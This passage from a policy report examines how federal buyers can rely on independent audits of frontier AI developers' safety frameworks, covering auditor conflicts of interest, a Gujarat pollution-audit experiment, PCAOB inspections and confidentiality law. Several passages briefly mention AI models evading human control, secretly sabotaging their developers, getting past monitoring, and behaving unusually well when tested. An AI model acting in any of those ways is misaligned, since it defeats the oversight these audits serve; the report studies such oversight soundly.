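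The deadline for appointing an auditor falls a month before the standards are due, so a company and its auditor may have to agree on the scope of an audit before either knows exactly what it will measure. As Stan noted, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing an engagement letter and then wait a year for a report.

The accord also leaves open who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that it does not define what qualifications auditors need, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep the promise even if one company's auditor tested its controls thoroughly and the other's reviewed only a narrow set that the auditor had helped design.

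Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and has already certified one of the signatories. Rules that favored accredited firms would bring it business. Her objection is still sound, because anyone can compare the accord with FedRAMP or CMMC and see that it lacks their entry requirements for assessors. Her proposed remedy deserves more caution, because accreditation covers only a stated scope. Desai acknowledges that neither assurance professionals nor technical evaluators are automatically qualified to assess every aspect of an AI system.

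A contracting officer can already get some value from the accord by using the solicitation to ask a signatory to name its auditor, provide the scope of the audit and deliver the report by a fixed date. The officer should treat the report as evidence about the company's controls, since the accord does not require the auditor to assess whether the safety framework itself is adequate.

### Who could do the work

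Homewood and colleagues concluded in 2025 that people who understand frontier models and people who know how to audit a company mostly work at different organizations. The reviews completed so far are consistent with this.

Research organizations such as METR have the most relevant technical experience. In 2025, OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5 before its release, shared some of the model's reasoning, and answered questions about its training. METR estimated that the model would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person a little over two hours. It concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk through the routes METR had examined, such as greatly accelerating AI research or evading human control.

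That was a valuable second opinion, but it fell well short of an independent audit. METR relied partly on OpenAI's assurances about how it trained the model. Because METR had received confidential information, OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the report before publication. A federal buyer should not accept a review on those terms, since a reader can't know what the developer might have blocked.

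METR's review of Anthropic's first sabotage risk report, published in October 2025, was closer to an adequacy review. Anthropic had argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by secretly working against people was very low but not negligible. METR saw material that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It agreed with the overall conclusion but disagreed with parts of the reasoning and with how strongly some of the evidence supported it. An official could learn more from this than from a simple pass. But the review covered only one kind of risk, and METR examined Anthropic's written argument without auditing the company's records to check every fact in it.

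METR's three-week exercise inside Anthropic in 2026 examined a single system in more depth. None of the three was a full compliance review. METR is also a small non-profit with its own research to do, so it could not easily review every frontier developer twice a year.

Audit and security firms, by contrast, have larger staffs, established rules for handling evidence, and experience telling clients things they don't want to hear. Some are adding technical tests. Desai points to a new offering from the American Institute of CPAs and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which combines a standard examination of a firm's security controls with a certification for AI agents, and retests the agents every quarter. Quarterly testing suits fast-changing products much better than a yearly audit. But a government worried about bioweapons needs a different test from a business that wants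 a reliable customer service agent.

New bodies could help bring the two groups together. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit launched in January 2026 by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, develops methods and standards for auditing frontier developers. It has proposed four levels of assurance, from limited, time-bound audits to continuous checks that would remain reliable even if a developer tried to deceive the auditor. A buyer could use these levels to specify how thorough a review should be. AVERI will probably contribute mainly by giving assessors better criteria, which won't by itself increase the number of people available to carry out reviews.

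The most practical arrangement for now is a joint team in which an audit firm examines records and interviews staff while technical specialists test the model and its safeguards. The FRONTIER Act would allow this by letting an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment while remaining responsible for all of it. Subcontractors would have to meet the same rules on qualifications and conflicts of interest. These rules are sensible but could considerably reduce the number of eligible specialists, because many people with the right skills have worked for a frontier developer or hope to.

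### Would a market develop?

ARI judges that no healthy market for these assessors exists yet, so it wants to bring private bodies in gradually. Supporters of the House proposals put more weight on how quickly private bodies could adapt, an argument Trahan's office made for the June draft. Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for licensed verification, praised the FRONTIER Act for letting competing organizations improve their methods under one public standard, with the government able to revoke the licenses of those whose work fails. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation similarly argued that licensing assessors keeps detailed technical standards out of the law, where they would soon become outdated.

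The supporters are probably right that Congress could not update statutes as often as developers revise their frameworks, which is several times a year. But a government office can also update its tests without new legislation, as CAISI does, so the slowness of Congress is a stronger argument against writing tests into law than for using private reviewers.

The argument from competition also depends on having several capable assessors. Perhaps fewer than ten companies would meet the FRONTIER Act's threshold for adequacy reviews, which would leave enough work for only a few specialist firms. If two firms held licenses and the Under Secretary revoked one, the remaining firm might not have the staff to take on the other's clients, so the government would be reluctant to use its main penalty. Since developers would choose their own assessors, firms might compete for clients by being lenient as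 well as by doing good work.

The present evidence therefore better supports ARI's caution. But waiting for a market to appear is also a problem, because no firm will build an expensive team without customers. The accord may create some demand in the next few months. The FRONTIER Act would also require GAO to report every year on how many IVOs hold licenses, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are, so Congress would learn early of a shortage like the one in CMMC.

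Until a licensing system exists, a contracting officer who accepts a private review has to do some of the vetting. The officer can ask for separate proof of auditing and technical competence, the reviewers' names and backgrounds, and a list of what they could not examine. A short list of exclusions with good reasons is more reassuring than a general statement that the reviewers had full access. If no one at the agency can judge the technical credentials, CAISI's staff could do so much faster than they could complete a full review.

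## Conflicts of interest when developers pay their assessors

Even a highly qualified assessor can have a reason to go easy on a developer that pays for its review. Stan reported that the six companies that signed the White House accord are hiring their own auditors, and the FRONTIER Act would also have each developer hire its own assessor. An agency that wants to buy the product has a conflict of interest too, but its income doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill.

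### How the developer's money affects the result

Before a review begins, a developer can ask several assessors how they would interpret a vague threshold, then hire the one with the most convenient answer. This can do harm even if nobody lies, because assessors who interpret promises generously win more work, and stricter ones have to relax their standards or find other clients.

The developer usually negotiates the scope as well. In the coding example, it could pay for a review of only the March version of its model. The report would be accurate and favorable, but it wouldn't cover the June version that the agencies are using. Desai points out that a developer may also try to narrow the scope when it dislikes a finding.

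The prospect of contract renewal is probably the strongest influence on an assessor. An IVO would report at least twice a year under the FRONTIER Act, so one client could pay it fees for years. An assessor that fails a framework may lose that income within months, while one that passes a weak framework may never suffer for it, because catastrophes are rare.

Large audit firms can also sell tax advice, security work or help designing controls to the developer they review. Those contracts may be worth more than the review, and a firm that helped design a control would later judge its own advice.

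The FRONTIER Act would bar the most obvious conflicts of interest in the yearly compliance audit. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make payment depend on the result. The developer could still choose its auditor and decline to rehire it. For adequacy reviews, the bill leaves most conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary, who would have to require IVOs to report their funding sources and check the independence of their own staff and leaders.

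### Ties other than fees

Even an assessor that charges nothing may depend on the developer for access. Only the developer can supply its internal logs or a version of its model that refuses fewer requests, and a research group can do much less of its work without them. To keep that access, it may accept terms like OpenAI's right to approve METR's GPT-5 report. The FRONTIER Act's access rights would reduce this dependence for IVOs, which would also have to describe any material limit on their access in the report.

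Past and prospective jobs also tie assessors to developers. A former employee of the developer knows where to look for problems but may be judging friends' work. A reviewer who hopes to join the company has a reason to be lenient.

Former employees may also still own shares in the developer, and a non-profit assessor may rely on a donor who has invested in it. An assessor who owns shares in a competitor could instead gain from a harsh report. The FRONTIER Act's ban on financial interests clearly covers the audit firm, but the text doesn't specify whether it also covers individual auditors' shares.

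In the solicitation, a contracting officer can ask what share of the assessor's revenue comes from the developer, what other services the assessor sells to the developer, what shares its staff hold and where they used to work, who wrote the scope of the assessment, and whether the developer recently dismissed another assessor. Disclosure helps the officer decide how much weight to give a favorable report, though it won't remove a conflict.

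### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor comes from a two-year randomized experiment in the western Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran it with the state's pollution regulator in factories, most of them textile plants, and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

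Since 1996, the state had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent the results to the regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit no more than 15 plants a year. An audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for false reports.

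Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000 rupees. The researchers concluded that auditors often skipped some of the required measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a new system and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system made four changes:

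- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

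Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Their reports were especially inaccurate for airborne particles. They put 93% of plants within the limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Many of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

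The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants in the new system than among those in the old one. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network that the four economists belong to, puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so the dirtiest plants risked the most from an honest report.

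Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they could not measure the effect of each one. There are hints that accuracy pay and rechecks each helped, since reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, and auditors in the old system became more accurate after someone rechecked one of their clients. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without rechecks, an auditor could keep a higher fee without measuring more accurately, and random assignment would do little good if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

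In 2015, Gujarat extended the reform across the state. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the plants nor the regulators can choose them, and the plants pay a fixed price.

### How much of this applies to AI

The finding about incentives probably carries over to AI assessors. They may be more careful of their reputations than Gujarat's auditors were, since there would be only a few of them and they would be known across the field. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that reputation can matter more in a concentrated market, but add that recent American history shows it isn't enough without oversight. They also cite research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Three weeks inside a laboratory with employee-like access could easily have that effect.

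Rechecks are harder to transfer to framework reviews. A second team can measure the same smokestack ten days later, at little cost, and compare the results. Parts of a framework review can be rechecked in a similar way. Another team could rerun the ten attacks in the coding example, if the developer keeps a copy of the exact model and tools, or draw a new sample of system logs. This would cost far more than an air sample, but a large discrepancy would still be a reason to question the first result.

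A judgment of adequacy cannot be checked by repeating it, as a measurement can. If one assessor thinks a threshold of 50 computers is low enough and another disagrees, neither has necessarily done poor work or given in to pressure. Paying them to agree would only encourage them to guess each other's answers. Paying assessors for accuracy therefore suits model tests and samples of compliance records. For adequacy, a second reviewer could check whether the first considered the relevant evidence and applied the same standard to competing developers.

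The effect on behavior might also be smaller than in Gujarat. The worst polluters there cut their pollution because the regulator could shut them down, while a contracting officer can only take away a developer's federal business.

### What inspections of financial auditors show

Financial audits are closer to framework reviews because they require judgment as well as measurement. Public companies hire and pay their own auditors, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects those auditors. Congress created the board in 2002 through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. ARI used the board as the model for government supervision of AI assessors.

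The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others every three years. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. Such a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts are wrong. Inspectors tend to choose riskier audits, so that share is probably higher than it would be across all audits.

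The figures below are for the four largest firms (the Big Four). The 2020 to 2024 figures come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, and the 2025 figure comes from Flook (2026), *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*.

| Inspection year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
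| Big Four audits with a serious deficiency | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

Other firms did worse. The PCAOB reported a deficiency rate of 46% across all inspected firms in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The next two large firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33% in 2025. The 2025 rate for audits of brokerage firms was 66%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

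These numbers measure careless or incomplete work, not bias, and some of it would occur no matter who paid. But they show that two decades of inspections have not made audits reliably good, even in a profession with detailed standards, which AI assessors would lack at first.

The sudden improvement in 2025 raises a different concern. By then the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the board, had new leadership. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members and cut the board's budget and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds that chance explains the Big Four's improvement at 1 in 14,000, and estimates that earlier trends would have produced a rate of 14% to 17%. The article suggests that the board or the SEC removed some findings after the firms objected, but describes this as speculation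 because the law keeps the process confidential.

Enforcement also fell. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reported 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51 a year earlier, while penalties halved to about $17.6 million. Outsiders can no longer tell whether the audits improved or the inspections got weaker. The same doubt could arise if CAISI supervised AI assessors while its staff reported informally to the White House, as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) says they have been asked to do.

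### Government payment and assignment

Under ARI's blueprint, developers would pay fees into a fund run by the regulator, which would then pay the assessors. This would stop developers from delaying payment during a dispute or offering a bonus for finishing quickly. But if developers still chose their assessors, each assessor would know which company had brought it the work.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which sets out AVERI's four levels of assurance, allows the audited company to pay its auditors at the first two levels. The second level calls for waiting periods before job moves, income from several sources and public terms of engagement. The third level requires the money to come from someone else, but the paper describes that level as very difficult to reach today. The conflict would therefore remain in the reviews that a federal buyer could realistically get soon.

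Having the government assign assessors addresses the conflict that arises when developers choose their own. ARI proposes starting with government examiners alone. Once enough accredited assessors existed for a risk area, each developer would choose one to work alongside the government. In the final phase, the developer would choose one assessor and the government would assign another. If their findings differed markedly, there would be a review, and an assessor found to have acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation. This is a good design because the chosen assessor would know that someone with no stake in pleasing the developer was examining the same facts.

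However, an official who assigns assessors could send the harshest one to a company the administration dislikes. A lottery like Gujarat's would prevent this, but it needs several qualified candidates without conflicts. If only two exist and one has recently advised the developer, the other is the only possible choice.

### The arithmetic of a revenue cap

ARI would also limit the share of an assessor's revenue that can come from any one developer. It gives no figure and says only that the cap should be "calibrated for the market's size". Market size matters because an ordinary-looking cap could leave room for only one specialist firm.

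Suppose there are six developers, each with one assessor, and no developer may provide more than 20% of its assessor's income. An assessor with no income besides these fees needs at least five clients, since four would average 25% each. Five are enough only if they all pay the same amount. Otherwise, the highest-paying client exceeds 20%, and the assessor needs all six.

The table shows how many such firms could survive at different caps, assuming equal fees. The last column applies if each developer has two assessors, as in ARI's final phase.

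| Cap on revenue from one developer | Clients each firm needs | Firms supported, one assessor per developer | Firms supported, two assessors per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 25% | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 33⅓% | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 50% | 2 | 3 | 6 |

ARI would accredit assessors separately for each risk area, but a firm that worked only on biological weapons would still need five of the six developers as clients.

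A tight cap could give each developer more influence. If an assessor with five clients lost one, the other four would each provide 25% of its revenue, and the assessor would breach the cap unless the sixth developer hired it. Any of the five could therefore threaten the assessor's license as well as its income by leaving.

Work outside frontier AI would ease the problem, because an assessor that earned half its revenue elsewhere would need only three developers as clients to stay under a 20% cap. A large accounting firm would easily stay under the cap, but such firms are also the most likely to sell developers other services. The cap should therefore count everything the developer and its affiliates pay, including consulting fees. A separate ban on selling other services to a company under review would be simpler to enforce. Sarbanes-Oxley already restricts what financial auditors can sell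 to their clients.

### Rotation and job moves

Rotation requires an assessor to give up a client after a fixed period. This limits how close the two can become, and the next assessor may find what the last one missed. ARI would require it for both private assessors and government teams. But false reports were common under Gujarat's old system despite its three-year limit, because each new auditor still needed to please the plant. Congress considered mandatory rotation for financial auditors in 2002 but did not require it, although three former SEC chairmen had supported it.

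Rotation also conflicts with the revenue cap. If a 20% cap leaves only one specialist firm, its clients have no other specialist to switch to. If each developer has two assessors and only two firms exist, both firms already assess every developer and could only swap roles. A 50% cap would support three firms, and with three-year terms each would spend six years away from a developer before returning. But each firm would depend on a single client for half its income, and the cap is meant to prevent that dependence.

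Another drawback of rotation in such a technical field is that a new team needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complex audits. Until the market grows, it may be better to keep the same firm for several years and rotate its lead reviewers. A new lead reviewer would be less attached to past judgments, although the firm would still want to keep the client.

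ARI's limits on job moves would stop both government and private reviewers from using an assessment to get a job at the company they review. ARI doesn't say how long the waiting period should be, and a long one for everyone could drive away specialists who are already scarce. A narrower rule would make the people who sign a report wait a year or two before joining the company they reviewed, and keep its recent employees and shareholders off the review team. That rule would do little about reviewers who hope to work in the industry eventually and don't want a reputation for being difficult.

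### Rechecks

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an earlier finding. The bill doesn't require a different assessor to do it, so the original firm might confirm its own work. The regulations should prohibit that. In Gujarat, the rechecks were done by colleges that never competed for the same audits, which also reduced the risk of collusion.

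ARI would have the government permanently carry out a share of all examinations, partly so that it could still reproduce private assessors' work. If officials rechecked only whole reviews, the sample would be small. With six developers each reviewed twice a year, a 20% recheck rate would cover two or three of the 12 reports, too few to tell a lenient assessor from an unlucky one. Officials would learn more by repeating a random sample of individual tests and record checks from every review, without telling the assessor in advance which ones.

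### Liability for a negligent review

An assessor that could be sued for careless work has a reason to resist a client's pressure. The FRONTIER Act's immunity would largely remove that reason for licensed IVOs. The immunity has an exception for willful misconduct, but victims would need clear and convincing evidence, and the exception wouldn't apply to an IVO that had complied with its duties and the government's rules. The immunity wouldn't cover the yearly compliance auditors.

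ARI accepts some protection from liability while government examiners are checking the same risks, because the public isn't yet relying on the private review. It would reduce that protection as private assessors take over. This is more sensible than permanent immunity, but a small firm could never pay the damages from a disaster that killed many people, and proving that a better review would have prevented it could take years.

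A buying agency could ask for the more modest right to recover the cost of replacing a careless review. The FRONTIER Act's immunity probably wouldn't prevent this, because it covers losses from a catastrophe. The assessor would need to promise in writing that the agency may rely on the report, with a stated limit on damages. Without that promise, the assessor could argue that it owed a duty only to the developer that hired it.

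## Protecting confidential information during review

An agency that relies on an assessor's report may need to see the evidence behind it, but the developer will want as few people as possible to see it. For example, a detailed log of test attacks lets a reviewer check the developer's claims, but it could also show an attacker which methods nearly worked.

### What would a leak do?

The table lists the sensitive material a reviewer is most likely to request, roughly in order of how much harm a leak could do.

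| Material | Harm from a leak | Task that needs it | What a redacted text can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a model with reduced safeguards | Someone could use the model directly in an attack | Model testing | Nothing, because testers have to run the model |
| Security arrangements for the weights | A thief could plan a way in, and nobody can recall stolen weights | Compliance, and adequacy of the security promises | That an outside security audit took place, with its date and scope |
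| Safeguard designs and their known weaknesses | Users could learn to evade filters and monitoring | Adequacy | That a safeguard exists, but not how well it works |
| Unpublished test results | Attackers could learn which methods nearly succeed | Model testing and adequacy | Which version the developer tested, how many times and with what score |
| Plans for unreleased models | Competitors could respond early, and investors could trade on the news | Adequacy of thresholds for the next model | The risk areas involved and a rough release date |

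A completeness review requires almost no confidential information, because the reviewer can check most elements against the published framework. But if the developer has blacked out the text under a required heading, someone has to read the full version to confirm that it contains a real commitment.

Suppose the developer in the coding example hands over its attack log without the tools and instructions its testers used. The log would show ten failures, but not whether the testers made a serious attempt. A public report can reasonably omit the tools and instructions, but it should include the date of the model version, which is useless to an attacker and shows that the agencies are using a different model.

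Reviewers rarely need a copy of the model's weights, which are the developer's most valuable asset. They can test the model on the developer's computers instead.

### The law for federal employees

The Trade Secrets Act covers both contracting staff and CAISI's testers. Under the Act, a federal employee who reveals a company's confidential business information without legal authority can face a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal.

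The Act has gaps. A developer can't sue under it, although it can ask a court to block a planned release. The Act generally doesn't cover the employees of a private firm that helps an agency with its review, so the agency needs non-disclosure agreements from them. It also doesn't reliably keep material within one office, since agencies can often share it with each other and congressional committees can demand it.

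Companies also have to label what they want protected. In a request for information from technology manufacturers, GSA promised to handle proprietary material under the Act but said it would not be liable for anything a company had not properly marked.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request an agency's records. Its fourth exemption protects trade secrets, and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from outside. In most disputed cases, courts used to require proof that release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in 2019 in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*.

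Information now counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary, so an agency that wants to protect a developer's evidence should give that assurance in writing before receiving it.

The ruling helps most with documents the developer supplies. An agency writes its own assessment, so the fourth exemption may cover only the passages that would reveal the developer's information. Another exemption protects internal deliberations, but usually not a final decision. The agency must also release any part of a record it can reasonably separate from the protected parts.

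Under purchasing law, agencies also generally can't release a company's competitive proposal under FOIA unless they have made it part of the contract. An officer could accidentally remove this protection by attaching the developer's full safeguard plans to the contract, and the agency would then have to rely on the fourth exemption. It would be safer to attach the public framework and only those confidential promises that the agency may need to enforce.

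A bid protest could also let more people see confidential information. If a losing bidder challenges the award at GAO, its outside lawyers may see the agency's evaluation under a protective order that forbids them to share it with their client.

### CAISI's research agreements

CAISI produces much of its sensitive information by testing models, and the Freedom of Information Act's fourth exemption is weakest for information the government creates. A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) can close much of this gap. The statute behind these agreements bars a federal laboratory from disclosing its partner's confidential information. It also lets the laboratory withhold, for up to five years, results that would have been confidential if the partner had produced them.

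A memorandum of understanding may not provide the same protection, even if it describes joint research, so the developer and CAISI should settle which kind of agreement covers the work. They should also agree that CAISI may share its findings with the buying agency, because a confidentiality promise made for research could otherwise keep the results from the contracting officer.

Early access under Executive Order 14409 also comes with protections covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, according to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). But an executive order can't add an exemption to FOIA, so these protections still depend on existing statutes, the terms of each agreement, or classification.

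### The law for private assessors

A private assessor's main duty of confidentiality comes from its contract with the developer. If the assessor leaks information, the developer can sue for breach of contract and, in many cases, for misuse of trade secrets. But damages may do little to repair the harm once a description of the developer's security is online.

Professional rules add some protection. Accountants generally may not disclose a client's confidential information without consent, with exceptions such as a valid subpoena. The standards for accredited inspection bodies and testing laboratories require legally enforceable commitments to confidentiality. An unaccredited research group may be bound only by its contract.

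An assessor's duty of confidentiality to the developer can cause a federal buyer as much trouble as a leak, because the assessor may be unable to show the agency its evidence or correct a misleading summary. Federal law protects individuals who confidentially report suspected lawbreaking to the government, but a broken safety promise isn't always illegal, so that protection may not apply. The solicitation should require the developer to agree in advance that the assessor can give the agency its full report and answer questions about it.

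The FRONTIER Act would let developers attach security conditions to an assessor's access. A developer could forbid its yearly compliance auditor to take notes or copy documents, and could require the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises. Conditions on an IVO's access would have to be reasonable and narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The looser rule for compliance auditors is a weakness, because an auditor without notes would have trouble proving later what a log contained.

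The version introduced in the U.S. House would also exempt IVO reports and supporting material from FOIA once the Under Secretary has them. The exemption doesn't mention compliance audits or copies that a buying agency obtains through its contract, so protecting those would probably still depend on FOIA's fourth exemption. State attorneys general could opt in to receive IVO reports, and the bill's FOIA exemption wouldn't by its terms cover requests under state public records laws.

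### What GSA's exemption leaves available

The revised clause that GSA proposed in June, in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), would not require contractors to disclose proprietary source code, model weights or trade secrets. Crowell & Moring saw this as a direct response to industry concerns about the March draft, which had no such protection. An officer should check the final clause's wording before relying on the June version.

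The exemption for source code and weights would barely hinder a framework review, but the one for trade secrets could. Under the usual federal definition, a trade secret can be almost any technical or business information that is valuable because its owner keeps it secret. A developer could claim its safeguard designs, its reasons for choosing a threshold and its unpublished test results as trade secrets, and these make up most of what a reviewer needs to judge whether the framework is adequate.

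A contract could adopt the narrower definition of a trade secret that some courts use under FOIA, which requires a direct link to how a company makes its product. In 1983, a federal appeals court used that definition to rule that safety data from studies of artificial eye lenses were not trade secrets, although they might still be confidential commercial information. A reviewer could argue the same about the results of a developer's safety tests. If that argument succeeded, the agency could see the results and still keep them private.

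The June draft also left the government a fairly broad right to documents. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) quotes the draft's list, which includes a model's decision-making processes, operational parameters, known limitations and performance metrics and, as in the March draft, any other information needed to evaluate the system. The contractor would provide these on request, under "appropriate confidentiality protections".

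A reviewer could therefore reasonably ask for system cards, security certificates and any test summaries that the developer already gives its large customers. But the draft covers only "existing commercial documentation or disclosures". If the developer in the coding example had never written down why it chose a network of 50 computers, the clause would not require it to write an explanation.

Many contractors don't have the developer's internal documents. The Coalition, which represents companies that sell to the government, objected that developers do not share such information with the firms that resell or integrate their models. It suggested that GSA instead negotiate terms directly with frontier companies and publish a list of those it accepts. That would suit framework reviews because the developer could send confidential evidence to the government without showing it to a reseller.

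Industry also objected to the draft's requirement for records of how a model processes a request. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, warned in its *Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026) that the records could expose proprietary reasoning. It wanted GSA to limit them to what the government needs to manage, secure and troubleshoot its own use. That limit is sensible for an ordinary software purchase, but a framework reviewer may also need records about models the agency never uses.

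An officer who needs more than the clause provides should ask for it separately in the solicitation. The solicitation should name the documents and state that GSA's exemption doesn't limit the request.

### Reading rooms, secure computers and access logs

For written material, the simplest precaution is a reading room at the developer's offices with offline computers. Reviewers can study safeguard designs, security plans and board minutes there but cannot take copies away. They still need notes, so as a compromise, the developer could check the notes for specified secrets before they leave the building, while the assessor keeps the originals in a sealed file on site.

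An agency that reads a document without taking a copy probably creates fewer records that could be subject to FOIA, but it also has less evidence to defend its decision if a losing bidder protests. The developer should therefore promise to preserve the exact documents the reviewers saw. The FRONTIER Act would require IVOs and the developers they assess to keep each unredacted report and its supporting material for at least five years.

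Model testing needs a secure computing site, and the tester may have secrets to protect too. Letson and colleagues noted that the June draft allowed the government to withhold its benchmarks, test data and methods from contractors. If CAISI ran private test questions on a developer's ordinary servers, the developer could record them and train its next model on them. If the developer sent its model to a government site, the model could leak. For the most sensitive tests, an isolated site could let the developer control the model's weights and the tester control the questions, with neither able to copy the other's material.

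The Business Software Alliance opposed undisclosed tests because companies can't design products to meet criteria they can't see. This objection is reasonable, but the government could address much of it by publishing which ability each test measures and the passing score while keeping the questions private. The group also wanted advance notice of tests, which helps developers protect their secrets but also gives them time to prepare a model that behaves unusually well.

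Some work, including any review that uses the NSA's classified benchmark, requires staff with security clearances. Levi and colleagues advised developers to plan for clearances for their own staff so that they can take part in classified evaluations. A clearance shows only that the government trusts someone with secrets, so the agency has to check separately that the person understands AI models and has no shares in a competitor.

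Wherever the review takes place, an access log should record who opened which file and when, and both sides should keep a copy. The log makes a leak easier to trace, though it can't stop a reviewer from remembering what they read. The agency can also use the log to check whether the assessor opened the evidence cited in its report.

### Who controls the report?

Reviewers usually reconcile secrecy with publication by writing two reports, a full one for the buyer and a shorter one for the public. This works only if the developer can't rewrite the findings in either. Recent reviews have varied a good deal in how much the developer could change.

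METR disclosed that OpenAI had the right to approve METR's 2025 report on GPT-5, and noted that no such condition had applied to the other reports on its website. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report is a better example to follow, because people who couldn't see the passages Anthropic withheld could at least read the opinion of a reviewer who had seen them.

Government testers have also had unusually close access. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute versions of its models without safeguards, along with internal documents on how the safeguards worked. The testers found weaknesses, which Anthropic then worked to fix. However, the public learned what the testers had found largely from Anthropic, and a buyer should prefer to hear it from the testers.

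When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach in 2026, they disclosed the limits on their access. Such disclosure is valuable because it lets a buyer see which findings depend on the developer's word. METR also found flaws in Anthropic's monitoring system that year. A developer can reasonably ask an assessor not to publish such flaws until the developer has fixed them, but the delay should have an end date.

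The FRONTIER Act would separate the government's report from the public one fairly well. The IVO would send the government's copy directly, so the developer couldn't edit it. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version. It could remove only what was reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety, national security or privacy. It would also have to describe and justify each kind of redaction.

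If the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction removed too much, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it. The bill gives buying agencies, journalists and researchers no right to request that review. It also includes no similar process for compliance audits, although the Under Secretary could create one by regulation.

The developer would publish the summary as well, which is risky. Zhu found that developers' accounts of their own framework revisions often left out material changes, and a developer might be just as selective about an unfavorable review. It would be better for the assessor to write the summary.

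A buying agency can put stronger terms in its own contract now. The contract could give the developer ten working days to correct factual errors and propose redactions on listed grounds, but no power to change the findings. The agency would receive the full report at the same time as the developer, and an official not involved in the purchase would settle disputes over the public version.

The bill would normally require developers to publish a report on each new model's risks by the time they release it. They could postpone publication if the first customers received the model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, as long as they sent the report to the Under Secretary. A model built for an intelligence agency might therefore never have a public report, so the agency would need to obtain the private one.

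### Secret verdicts and outside scrutiny

The argument for secrecy is strongest when publication would help an attacker. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticizes the NSA's classified benchmark but acknowledges that classifying it is meant to stop adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. A public list of gaps in a developer's monitoring would pose a similar danger. Engineers may also discuss a failed safeguard more freely if their words won't appear in a news story.

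But outsiders can't find mistakes in decisions they can't see. Hickok objects that the executive order requires no unclassified summary for Congress, gives GAO no role, and leaves researchers unable to learn how the government set its threshold or how consistently it applies that threshold. She contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where some combination of published criteria, public comment and lasting records lets courts and independent experts examine decisions. A company that loses a contract because of a secret decision also has a harder time challenging it.

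The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex supports her argument. The Midas Project could make its complaint only because the framework and the model's safety report were public. A confidential review might have missed the ambiguity that the complaint exposed, and outsiders would not have known to ask about it.

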